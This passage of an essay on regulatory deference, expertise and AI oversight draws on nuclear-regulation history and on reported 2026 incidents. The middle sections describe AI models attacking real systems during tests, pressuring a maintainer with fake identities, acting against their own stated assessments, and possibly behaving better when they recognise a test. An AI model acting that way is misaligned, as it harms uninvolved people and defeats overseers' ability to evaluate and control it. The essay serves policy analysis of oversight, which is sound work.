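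If a developer has a bias of 0.2, the regulator loses 0.04 by handing over the decision, whatever the range. When W is 1, the regulator loses 0.083 by deciding alone, so it should hand over the decision. When W is 0.5, it loses 0.021 by deciding alone, so it should keep the decision. The regulator should hand over the decision once W exceeds about 0.69. Someone can therefore win the decision for the developer by persuading the regulator that the subject is twice as uncertain as it had thought, even though the developer is just as biased as before. When W doubles from 0.5 to 1, the most bias the regulator should accept rises from 0.14 to 0.29.

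If the range is 1, the regulator gains from believing this, because its expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.04. The developer's expected loss, measured from the setting it prefers, falls from 0.123 to zero. A true claim can therefore benefit the public while benefiting the developer who makes it nearly three times as much. If the range is actually 0.5, the developer has persuaded the regulator to accept an expected loss of 0.04 when the regulator could have made the decision itself with an expected loss of 0.021.

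In both cases an observer would see an agency doing what a company wanted, so deference alone is poor evidence of capture. To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require three things: an account of the public interest that could be proved wrong, a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. This test would cover a developer that knew the range was 0.5 and argued for 1, but not one that sincerely believed in the wider range, even though the public would lose just as much. The test is narrower than the ordinary meaning of capture, which also covers a regulator that an honest company has misled.

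### When the expert does not know either

The analysis so far assumes that the developer has perfect knowledge, and the statement "nobody fully understands the models" contradicts only that assumption. Let v be the average squared error in the developer's own best estimate. The average squared error from handing over the decision is now b² + v. Handing over makes sense only if b², the error from the developer's bias, is smaller than W²/12 − v, the amount by which the developer's knowledge reduces the error.

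Taken literally, the claim that nobody understands AI is an argument against deferring to the people who make it. If nobody understands the system, the developer is guessing just as the regulator is, and v equals W²/12. With a range W of 1 and a bias of 0.2, the regulator's expected loss is 0.123 if it hands the decision over and 0.083 if it decides alone. Even a developer with no bias would do no better than the regulator.

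The same holds for any new uncertainty that the two sides share, because opacity favours insiders only where they understand more than outsiders do. Suppose researchers discover unexpected behaviour that widens the range from 0.5 to 1 and baffles the developer as much as everyone else. The loss from deciding alone rises by 0.0625, but v rises by the same amount, so the regulator should still keep the decision.

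Insiders can reply that they often are, and that they needn't understand everything. A developer who could tell only whether the best setting lay in the upper or lower half of the range would have a v of 0.021. Handing over the decision would then leave the regulator with an expected squared error of 0.061, still less than the 0.083 from keeping it. With a bias of 0.2 and a range of 1, the developer needs to remove only about half of the regulator's expected squared error for handing over to be better. People who have watched a model train, run thousands of tests on it and read its written reasoning may well manage that, even if they can't fully explain a single output.

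This reply is a good one, but it applies only to questions on which the developer knows more than the regulator. A developer can know a lot about how often its model fails a safety test and much less about how the model will behave in situations that no one has tried. The developer's v is as large as the regulator's on the question of how many wrongful refusals are too many. Where the developer does know more, a regulator who obtains its test results or training records narrows their own range and has less need to defer.

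US courts have deferred to nuclear regulators on the grounds that the regulators knew more, and banking regulators have let banks use their own risk models on the grounds that the banks knew more. In both settings, someone could have asked how much more the regulators or banks knew and on which subjects.

### Advice, limits and other complications

The regulator could also ask the developer for advice before deciding. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) showed that a principal does better to hand over control than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

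A biased expert exaggerates, and the listener knows it. If the best setting can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and the bias is 0.2, a developer whose statements nobody can check can credibly convey only whether the best setting is in the strictest tenth of the range. If the regulator relied on anything more precise, the developer would gain by exaggerating. So the regulator learns very little and picks the midpoint of the part the developer names, either 0.05 or 0.55. With a range of 0.5 and the same bias, no unchecked statement is credible.

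The regulator could also let the developer choose freely up to a limit. In this example, the best limit is 0.8 when the range is 1, and 0.3 when the range is 0.5.

| What the regulator does (developer's bias 0.2, developer fully informed) | Expected cost, W = 1 | Expected cost, W = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decides alone | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| Asks for advice, then decides | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| Hands over completely | 0.040 | 0.040 |
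| Hands over up to a limit | 0.029 | 0.019 |

Letting the developer decide up to a limit gives the smallest loss in both columns, so even a very uncertain regulator has no reason to give the developer unlimited discretion. A veto works differently from a limit. Dessein found that keeping one usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, presumably because experts facing a veto propose whatever they think will be approved.

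People don't follow the theory of delegation very closely. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) had laboratory participants play managers and workers choosing among three projects. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, project A would earn the manager 120 and the worker 10, project C would earn the manager 10 and the worker 120, and project B would earn each of them 80. A manager could take the worker's advice, let the worker choose, or let the worker choose with some projects ruled out. In theory, a manager who lets the worker choose should allow all three projects if the chance that both want the same one is above 70%, rule out C if it is between about 52% and 70%, and allow only A if it is lower.

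Managers who delegated did tighten the restrictions when conflict was more likely. But the choice between delegating and asking for advice bore no clear relation to how well the two sides' interests matched, and managers often kept the decision. Advice also worked better than the simplest predictions. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when they didn't, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suspect that a few trusting managers gave workers a reason to be honest. They also point out that Dessein's result can fail when the expert is not fully informed, or when the size of the conflict depends on something only the expert knows. The experiment varied how often interests clashed but not how hard the situation was to understand, so it can't confirm that opacity makes people hand over decisions. It does suggest that reluctance to give up control works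 against any such tendency.

The figure of W²/12 assumes that every point in the range is equally likely. A regulator of AI may not be able to assume even that, in which case the figure does not apply. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) deals with a principal who cannot assign probabilities to the possibilities and knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias. The rule that best protects such a principal in the worst case is the one designed for an agent whose bias is at that limit. Squared error also understates the harm if some mistakes are irreversible.

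The bias can change, or appear to. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the older the commission grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Regulators who come to share an industry's outlook will think its bias is small and defer to it more than they should. Carpenter and Moss warn that scholars have quoted Olney's letter for decades as proof of regulatory capture, though it is evidence only of what one interested lawyer expected.

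Knowledge isn't fixed either. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty 2013) recounts that after the 2008 financial crisis, some reformers wanted to break up large banks and restrict what they could sell, while opponents wanted government to stay out. Congress compromised with the Dodd-Frank Act, which left the industry's basic structure alone but gave regulators more capacity to monitor it. In the terms used here, Congress was trying to make W smaller. This is hard when the people who understand the business all work for the firms.

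McCarty later modeled that situation in *The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry* (2017). The agency in the model has no independent expertise and can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the policy, the closer the outcome gets to what the firm wants. When the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns against the firm. An AI developer that expects its regulator to turn test results into stricter rules likewise has a reason to run fewer tests, which leaves both of them knowing less than they could.

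## How insiders become the only recognised experts

McCarty's model starts with an agency that has no expertise of its own. By contrast, when nuclear power began in the United States, the agency that regulated reactors also held most of the knowledge about them and decided who else could see it. This arrangement lasted almost thirty years, and it shows how insiders can gain nearly all the epistemic authority in a field. Secrecy and technical difficulty keep knowledge within a small group, which decides who may join. Outsiders who object haven't seen the evidence, so insiders can dismiss their objections as fear.

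### A regulator that also promoted reactors

The law that created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 also made information about producing nuclear weapons or nuclear energy secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out. The information stayed secret until the AEC chose to release it. A physicist therefore needed the AEC's permission to see much of the evidence that a critic of the AEC would want. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors, and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its dangers.

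The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the AEC's own advisory committee on reactor safety wrote that it lacked the information to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit could run there without endangering the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and at first refused to publish the committee's letter. Labour unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the AEC, accepting that it could wait to make its final judgement on safety until the reactor was ready to run. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

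The AEC also withheld research on how bad an accident could be. In 1957 it had published a worst-case estimate of 3,400 deaths. An update in the mid-1960s put the figure as high as 45,000, but the AEC did not release the update until 1973, when a lawyer threatened to sue for it.

Memos exchanged in 1972 show the conflict inside the agency. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser, proposed that the AEC stop accepting a type of reactor building that relies on a pool of water to condense escaping steam. Joseph Hendrie, a senior colleague on the regulatory side, found the idea attractive in some ways but replied that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". This was a promoter's reason. A regulator with no stake in the industry might also have rejected the proposal, but on the ground that the buildings were safe enough.

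In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The people and the methods mostly carried over, and so did a large unfinished study.

### The reactor safety study

The AEC wanted a figure for the chance of a major accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who proposed to calculate the figure with fault trees. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a flood that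 disables both pumps occurs one time in 1,000, losing both becomes about eleven times as likely. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst has thought of the flood. Hanauer was persuaded by the method but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that is one meltdown every 200 years on average. Most people learned about the study through its Executive Summary, which answered questions such as whether a power plant could explode like an atom bomb and compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979) recounts that people quoted the summary extensively as evidence that reactors were extremely safe, while the Union of Concerned Scientists,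 a group critical of the industry, objected.

Insiders had done much of the early checking. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), the agency's regulatory staff commented on a draft that the agency had commissioned. Officials also worried about misuse of the study, but they seem to have worried about the wrong people. In a record of its consultations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that the Environmental Protection Agency had advised it to quickly document the study's "misuse by the public".

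After complaints reached Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included Walter Loewenstein from the utilities' research institute and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had criticised the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the fault-tree method. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that it had greatly understated its margins of error. They also complained that reviewers struggled to follow any calculation from start to finish. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes their verdict that the Executive Summary "is a poor description of the contents of the report".

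WASH-1400 treated its probabilities as uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, so the chance of a meltdown might be as high as one in 4,000 per reactor per year. If the right factor were 50, the chance might be as high as one in 400, and a country with 100 reactors could then expect a meltdown every four years.

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by then chaired by Joseph Hendrie, accepted the Risk Assessment Review Group's main criticisms in a policy statement that Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress. The Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's Executive Summary, agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate, and no longer regarded its figure for the overall risk as reliable. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979) told the staff to send the group's report to everyone known to have received the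 study and never again to distribute the study without it.

The NRC did not conclude that reactors were dangerous. In a television discussion the following week, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said the study had understated the uncertainty but not necessarily the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* went further in the study's defence, estimating that the probabilities were most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. But it also estimated that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13, so even by this favourable account the insiders had claimed to know more than they did.

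Ten weeks after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with a minor fault and grew through operators' mistakes. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and this helped rescue its method, which the commission now says plays a major role in regulation. Outside review had improved a good method by removing a claim it could not support. The review worked because the reviewers could see the calculations and included people each side trusted.

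### Objections treated as feelings

In 1977 the British government held a public inquiry into whether the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels could build a reprocessing plant at Windscale, on the coast of Cumbria in north-west England. The plant would extract uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. Roger Parker, a High Court judge, heard evidence for 100 days and recommended approval.

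The sociologist Brian Wynne, who had taken part in the inquiry as an objector, argued in *Rationality and Ritual* (1982) that Parker had broken the dispute into separate questions of fact, as a court would. But many objectors mainly doubted that the company and its regulators would run the plant honestly and competently for decades, and feared that building it would commit Britain to reactors fuelled by plutonium. The inquiry could treat these concerns only as factual claims, which the company's experts could rebut, or as feelings, which the judge could acknowledge and set aside.

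Wynne was hardly neutral, and the inquiry did force the company's witnesses to answer hostile questions in public, which the AEC had rarely had to do. But the objectors' question was reasonable. In April 2005 staff at the finished plant discovered that about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had leaked inside it for months while operators missed or discounted the signs. Nothing escaped from the building. An inquiry that examined only the design would have revealed little about whether operators would pay attention to their instruments ten years after the plant opened.

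Others more bluntly attributed public concern to emotion. In 1980 the psychiatrist Robert DuPont published *Nuclear Phobia*, which applied ideas from the treatment of phobias to public fear of reactors. Some people were surely more afraid than the evidence warranted, but a frightened person can still be right that a company has understated its margins of error.

Moss (2021) argues in *The Objective Function* that AI researchers more often absorb criticism than dismiss it. Moss, an anthropologist, spent nearly two years among applied machine learning researchers at a New York laboratory, two training courses and several conferences. He concluded that when critics complained about unfairness, the field turned fairness into something it could measure and optimise with its own methods, while still resisting accountability from outside. Critics who accept this arrangement are heard, but they need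 machine learning skills to take part. Improving a fairness score does not address the objections of people who do not want any algorithm to decide their case.

### What the sheep farmers knew

In early May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the Cumbrian hills, not far from Windscale. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area and said the ban would last three weeks. Its scientists expected the caesium to bind to the soil, so that new grass would be clean. Caesium does bind to clay, but in the acid, peaty soil of the hills it stays available to plants, and the sheep kept eating it. In July ministers extended the ban indefinitely, and the government did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

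Wynne interviewed the farmers and described the episode in several papers, among them *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). Officials advised farmers to keep their sheep on the cleaner valley grass, but the farmers knew there was too little of it and that they would need it later in the year. Scientists also spread a clay mineral on the ground to lock up the caesium, and fenced sheep into plots to test whether it worked. The farmers warned that hill sheep, which are used to roaming, would do badly in pens and that this would spoil the comparison. According to Wynne, the scientists later dropped the experiments for much the same reason, without crediting the farmers.

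Measurements of the sheep refuted the three-week forecast, while the farmers corrected the advice and the experiment that followed. People often cite the case as proof that local knowledge beat science, but that description is less accurate. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that the farmers were uncertified experts on sheep and hill farming, not laypeople. On that reading, the case supports consulting people who have worked with the thing in question, whether or not the authorities recognise them, but not asking the general public about caesium chemistry. The officials didn't consult the farmers, partly because they did not know that their forecast depended on anything a farmer could tell them.

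### Courts at the frontiers of science

American courts have made deference to nuclear insiders a matter of law. In the leading case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that long-lived reactor waste, once buried, would have no significant effect on the environment. An environmental group argued that nobody could know this, and a lower court agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, noting that the NRC had openly considered the uncertainty and had used the assumption for a limited purpose. It added that when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

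The rule gives an agency the most freedom where it has the least evidence. The defence is that judges know even less. As in the delegation model, that justifies deference only on points where the agency knows more. The NRC's staff knew far more than the judges about geology and waste containers, but no one had observed how a repository performs over thousands of years, and the United States still hasn't opened one for used fuel from power reactors.

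In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a different kind of deference, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts must now decide for themselves what the law means, but the decision left deference on facts and policy in place. The Court confirmed this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), citing the 1983 case for the point that courts should be most deferential to an agency's scientific predictions. Agencies must still give their reasons. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court blocked an air pollution rule because the agency had not adequately answered an objection raised during consultation.

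Suppose Congress required a licence for AI models that pose an "unreasonable risk". A court would now decide what "unreasonable" means, but it would probably accept the licensing agency's forecast of what a model might do. Because the doctrine protects agencies, a developer would benefit only if the agency relied on the developer's tests. The doctrine currently has little to apply to, because the federal government has preferred voluntary steps that largely leave the companies to police themselves (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

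### Who can examine an AI model

AI developers have far less legal power over information than the AEC had, but they control most of what an investigator needs. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much investigators depend on access.

In July 2026 UK AISI was testing whether models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. In 10 of 122 runs, models had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Like the sheep farmers, the maintainer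 knew the relevant trade but held no official position in the matter.

| What an investigator might ask | What the answer requires | Who could work on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the model do? | Logs of its actions | The institute and Anthropic; the people it targeted saw part |
| How did it justify this? | Its full written reasoning | The institute and Anthropic |
| Would it act differently if the facts were clearer? | Repeated runs of the model with its safeguards off, and the computing power to do them | The institute and Anthropic |
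| What was happening inside the network? | The weights | Anthropic, as far as the published work shows |
| Why did training lead to this? | Training data and records | Anthropic |

When a model's record of a long task grows too large, software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted its code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation. The model attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When asked directly, it needed only about four of them to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section telling it not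 to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Only someone with the transcript and the model could have run this experiment. Even so, the institute could not explain why the model's answers differed from its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but write that they don't know enough about the training to explain the difference confidently.

The developer can also decide whether an examiner sees a model at all. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first submitting it to the institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes fears of a "protectionist" trend, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review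 amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) mentions British worries that only Washington would get to review such models. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access beyond American organisations. The US government had restricted exports of an earlier model that summer, so the decision may not have been entirely the company's. Järviniemi and colleagues include the model in their results, so the institute did get to test it later.

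### Developers investigating themselves

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three other incidents, in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It described these as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models had kept writing that their targets were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that account. Its researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

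The number of incidents also changed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that it should have included. Staff noticed the gap while collecting files for METR, an independent evaluator that was to review the incidents, and this led them to a fourth break-in. Preparing for the outside review had therefore improved Anthropic's own investigation before METR read any of the files. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

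Anthropic's self-investigation was not a whitewash. Its second account was harsher on its models than its first, and the company published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check. It also reported worse figures for its newer models than the institute later did. In Anthropic's re-creation of the incident, Mythos 5.1 and another recent model, Claude Opus 5, acted harmfully in roughly 30% of runs, against about 80% for Mythos 5. In the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The tests differ, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a company trying to flatter its products would have designed a gentler test. The weakness of self-investigation here was that, for about six weeks, nobody outside the company could correct the first account.

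UK AISI had interests of its own, because the July incident happened during a test it was running. It had deliberately left internet access on, it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. An institute in that position might prefer to blame the model, just as a developer might prefer to blame the test. UK AISI admitted these failings in August and asked METR for an independent review. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) appeared on the same day in October as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A small number of researchers on both sides had worked from the same unredacted transcripts, so each organisation knew that the other could contradict it.

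Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 behaved worst. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Anthropic pointed to improved training. The institute could not rule out that the newer models had become better at noticing when their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of samples, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Anthropic has some evidence for its view, since it found that more training of a certain kind reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Only Anthropic can run that experiment, so outsiders can question the conclusion but for now have to take the result on trust.

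### Learning of an incident from the company

Outsiders cannot investigate an incident they don't know about. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public.

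Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly criticised the 83-day delay. For up to 54 days, OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done, because no one had gone through the logs. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew but had not told Australia. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, but the second depended only on a decision to send an email. Services Australia then confirmed the weakness in its portal within five days, even though it took a day and a half to notice the message. It had the skill to investigate and lacked only the knowledge that there was something to look for. The government was also slow to pass on the news, which took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

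### When insiders leave

Former employees can describe what a company has not disclosed. On 5 October 2026, people who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the New York City Council that the companies were racing to build technology they did not know how to control. The best known, Jacob Coxon, had worked on training new models at Anthropic. According to Izaguirre, he said that the companies "move fast, break things, fix them later", and that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. The companies also sent representatives, who stressed their commitment to safety. When the council's speaker asked them how likely the worst case was, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 20%, since neither was acceptable.

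Coxon's account of the culture where he worked deserves more trust than his forecast about humanity. He saw the culture at first hand, and people who still work there can confirm or deny what he says. His forecast rests on judgement, and having trained models gives him only a modest advantage over others who have studied the question. People who stay also make alarming forecasts. Jones reports that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

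The nuclear industry had witnesses like these. In February 1976 three General Electric engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned and testified to Congress that reactors were unsafe. They too made sweeping statements, but they also described particular defects in designs they had worked on, including the steam-condensing buildings that Hanauer had questioned in 1972. Other engineers could check those claims. An AI researcher who resigns could likewise describe a test the company skipped or a warning managers overruled, though confidentiality agreements may make this risky. The New York council is considering a rule that would give whistleblowers a share of any fines.

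Even so, such testimony leaves insiders as the recognised experts. The witnesses Izaguirre describes all worked for an AI company or had recently left one, so listeners heard the case for and against the industry from people it had hired. Policy researchers face a milder version of the problem. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said that the public cannot fully rely on companies to report how safe their models are. Chan had just published a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a founder of Anthropic. Such collaboration gives researchers information they could not get otherwise, but readers have reason to ask what the industry co-authors would have refused to sign.

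### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could make it a crime to share what it knew, and no private group could have obtained a few kilograms of plutonium to test its claims. AI researchers, by contrast, publish a great deal, and some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. Outsiders with ordinary computers can study such a model as freely as its makers can, which is how Transluce traced a small model's mistake in comparing 9.11 and 9.9. But findings about an open model may not hold for the most capable closed models, whose release decisions matter most.

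Outsiders also depend on insiders' tools. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their 100 scenarios with a version of Petri, an auditing program that Anthropic created and made public, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 as the auditor. A government institute was examining Anthropic's model with Anthropic's software and another of Anthropic's models. This was more help than the AEC gave its critics, but a blind spot in the tools could affect both investigations at once.

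Nuclear insiders could justify their authority by their understanding of reactors. Engineers had designed every pump and valve, and because each part had a known job, they could draw a fault tree showing how failures of parts might combine to cause an accident. Nobody can draw such a tree for the billions of weights in a language model. The Atomic Energy Commission claimed too much certainty, whereas AI developers often admit that they don't understand their models. The developers' authority rests more on possessing the weights and records than on understanding the models.

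Inspection is the hardest part of nuclear oversight to apply to AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* includes the International Atomic Energy Agency among its six cases of AI oversight, but only as an analogy. The agency's inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, seal containers and compare the totals with a country's declarations. They treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. AI capabilities can't be weighed, and although a test can show that a model can do something, a failure may mean only that the examiner prompted it badly or that the model recognised the test. In the institute's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that the results it was receiving were fabricated, which left the researchers unsure how it would behave on the real internet. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips produce more capable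 models as training methods improve.

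## How claims of opacity direct research money

If a model can recognise a test and behave differently, funders have a reason to pay for research into the model's internals rather than its behaviour. To get that research funded, someone has to explain what isn't understood, name people who could work it out, and find a funder who agrees. Whoever chooses the research questions also influences who can check AI systems later, because a tool that needs a model's weights is of little use to people without them.

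### From explainable AI to AI Forge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started planning a programme on explainable AI in 2015. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), the programme's manager called machine learning models "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand" and listed questions a user might ask a model, such as "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?"

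DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, offered contracts and similar agreements but no grants. Such agreements generally let an agency set milestones, so DARPA kept more control over the research questions than a grant-giver would. Universities and defence contractors did the work. Oregon State University, for example, received $6.5 million. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the aim was to build models that were easier to explain and to design better ways of presenting the explanations, which required understanding the psychology of the people reading them. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Universities could still train many of the systems they wanted to explain in those years, but by 2025 a few companies owned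 the most capable models.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Breaking Defense quotes as conceding that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". The plan said this made advanced AI hard to use in defence and wherever else lives are at stake, and proposed a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness. It could not itself appropriate any money. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the same argument for spending, calling opacity "a serious national security risk" and welcoming the DARPA programme. The same inability to explain outputs would have justified funding the agencies that oversee lending or medical devices, but describing it as a military problem pointed to a military funder.

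DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced the resulting programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges and invites university teams to compete for projects. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a grants-advice site, puts the awards at $750,000 to $3 million each. Funding one project per challenge would therefore cost about $11 million to $45 million.

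DARPA's account of the January 2026 workshop that settled the challenges lists eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. It doesn't mention universities, although they do the research. DARPA also hopes the programme will lower the risk of these research directions enough for the companies to invest in them later. The public would then pay for the riskiest stage of research on the companies' own products, though DARPA says it is funding the work because it has no immediate commercial payoff and companies neglect it.

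The companies don't seem to have shaped the list entirely to suit themselves. One challenge is to find the causes of failures that emerge over many steps "without access to model internals", which most outside investigators lack. Another concerns interacting AI agents. In 2025 a researcher at the think tank IAPS had said the programme should add subjects, especially ones industry neglects, and gave multi-agent interactions as an example. But the challenges are mostly about helping operators and officials, and none covers how someone harmed by an AI system's decision could contest it.

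### Funds that developers help to pay for

The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The institute justifies the fund by saying that without such research, future systems may operate "in ways we cannot fully understand or control". In its first round, the fund awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The fund covers more than interpretability and accepts researchers from many disciplines.

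AI developers contribute to the fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Its grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, also lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences as supporters. The institute that leads the fund tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the fund depends partly on companies the institute examines. A researcher whose proposal might embarrass a contributor could reasonably wonder whether that will affect its chances, though the companies' involvement needn't bias any grant and the fund would be smaller without them.

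The institute has also funded research on how AI affects hospitals, energy grids and other systems that society relies on. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports 20 grants of up to £200,000 each. The £4M total is about a seventh of the Alignment Project's first round. These were seed grants, with larger ones planned, so the ratio may change.

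Philanthropists have made similar choices. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Several of the 21 research areas in the call concerned ways of looking inside models. Academics and independent groups could apply, which gave people outside AI companies a way into the field. Yet the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had been an early investor in Anthropic, so this money was not wholly separate from the developers.

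Developers can also fund their own research to close the gap in understanding. Amodei says Anthropic and "the field at large" are trying to do so. Axios reports that every leading developer now has a team trying to work out what its AI is doing. These teams can study the newest models before release, which no university can do without permission. But developers also choose what their teams study and can decide not to publish the findings.

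### The genome project's ethics budget

In 1988, James Watson, the first head of the genome office at the US National Institutes of Health, announced that part of the Human Genome Project's budget would fund the study of its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The two agencies paying for the project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, spent between 3% and 5% of their genome budgets on ELSI. On a planned total of $3 billion, that is between $90 million and $150 million, far more than anyone had spent on bioethics before.

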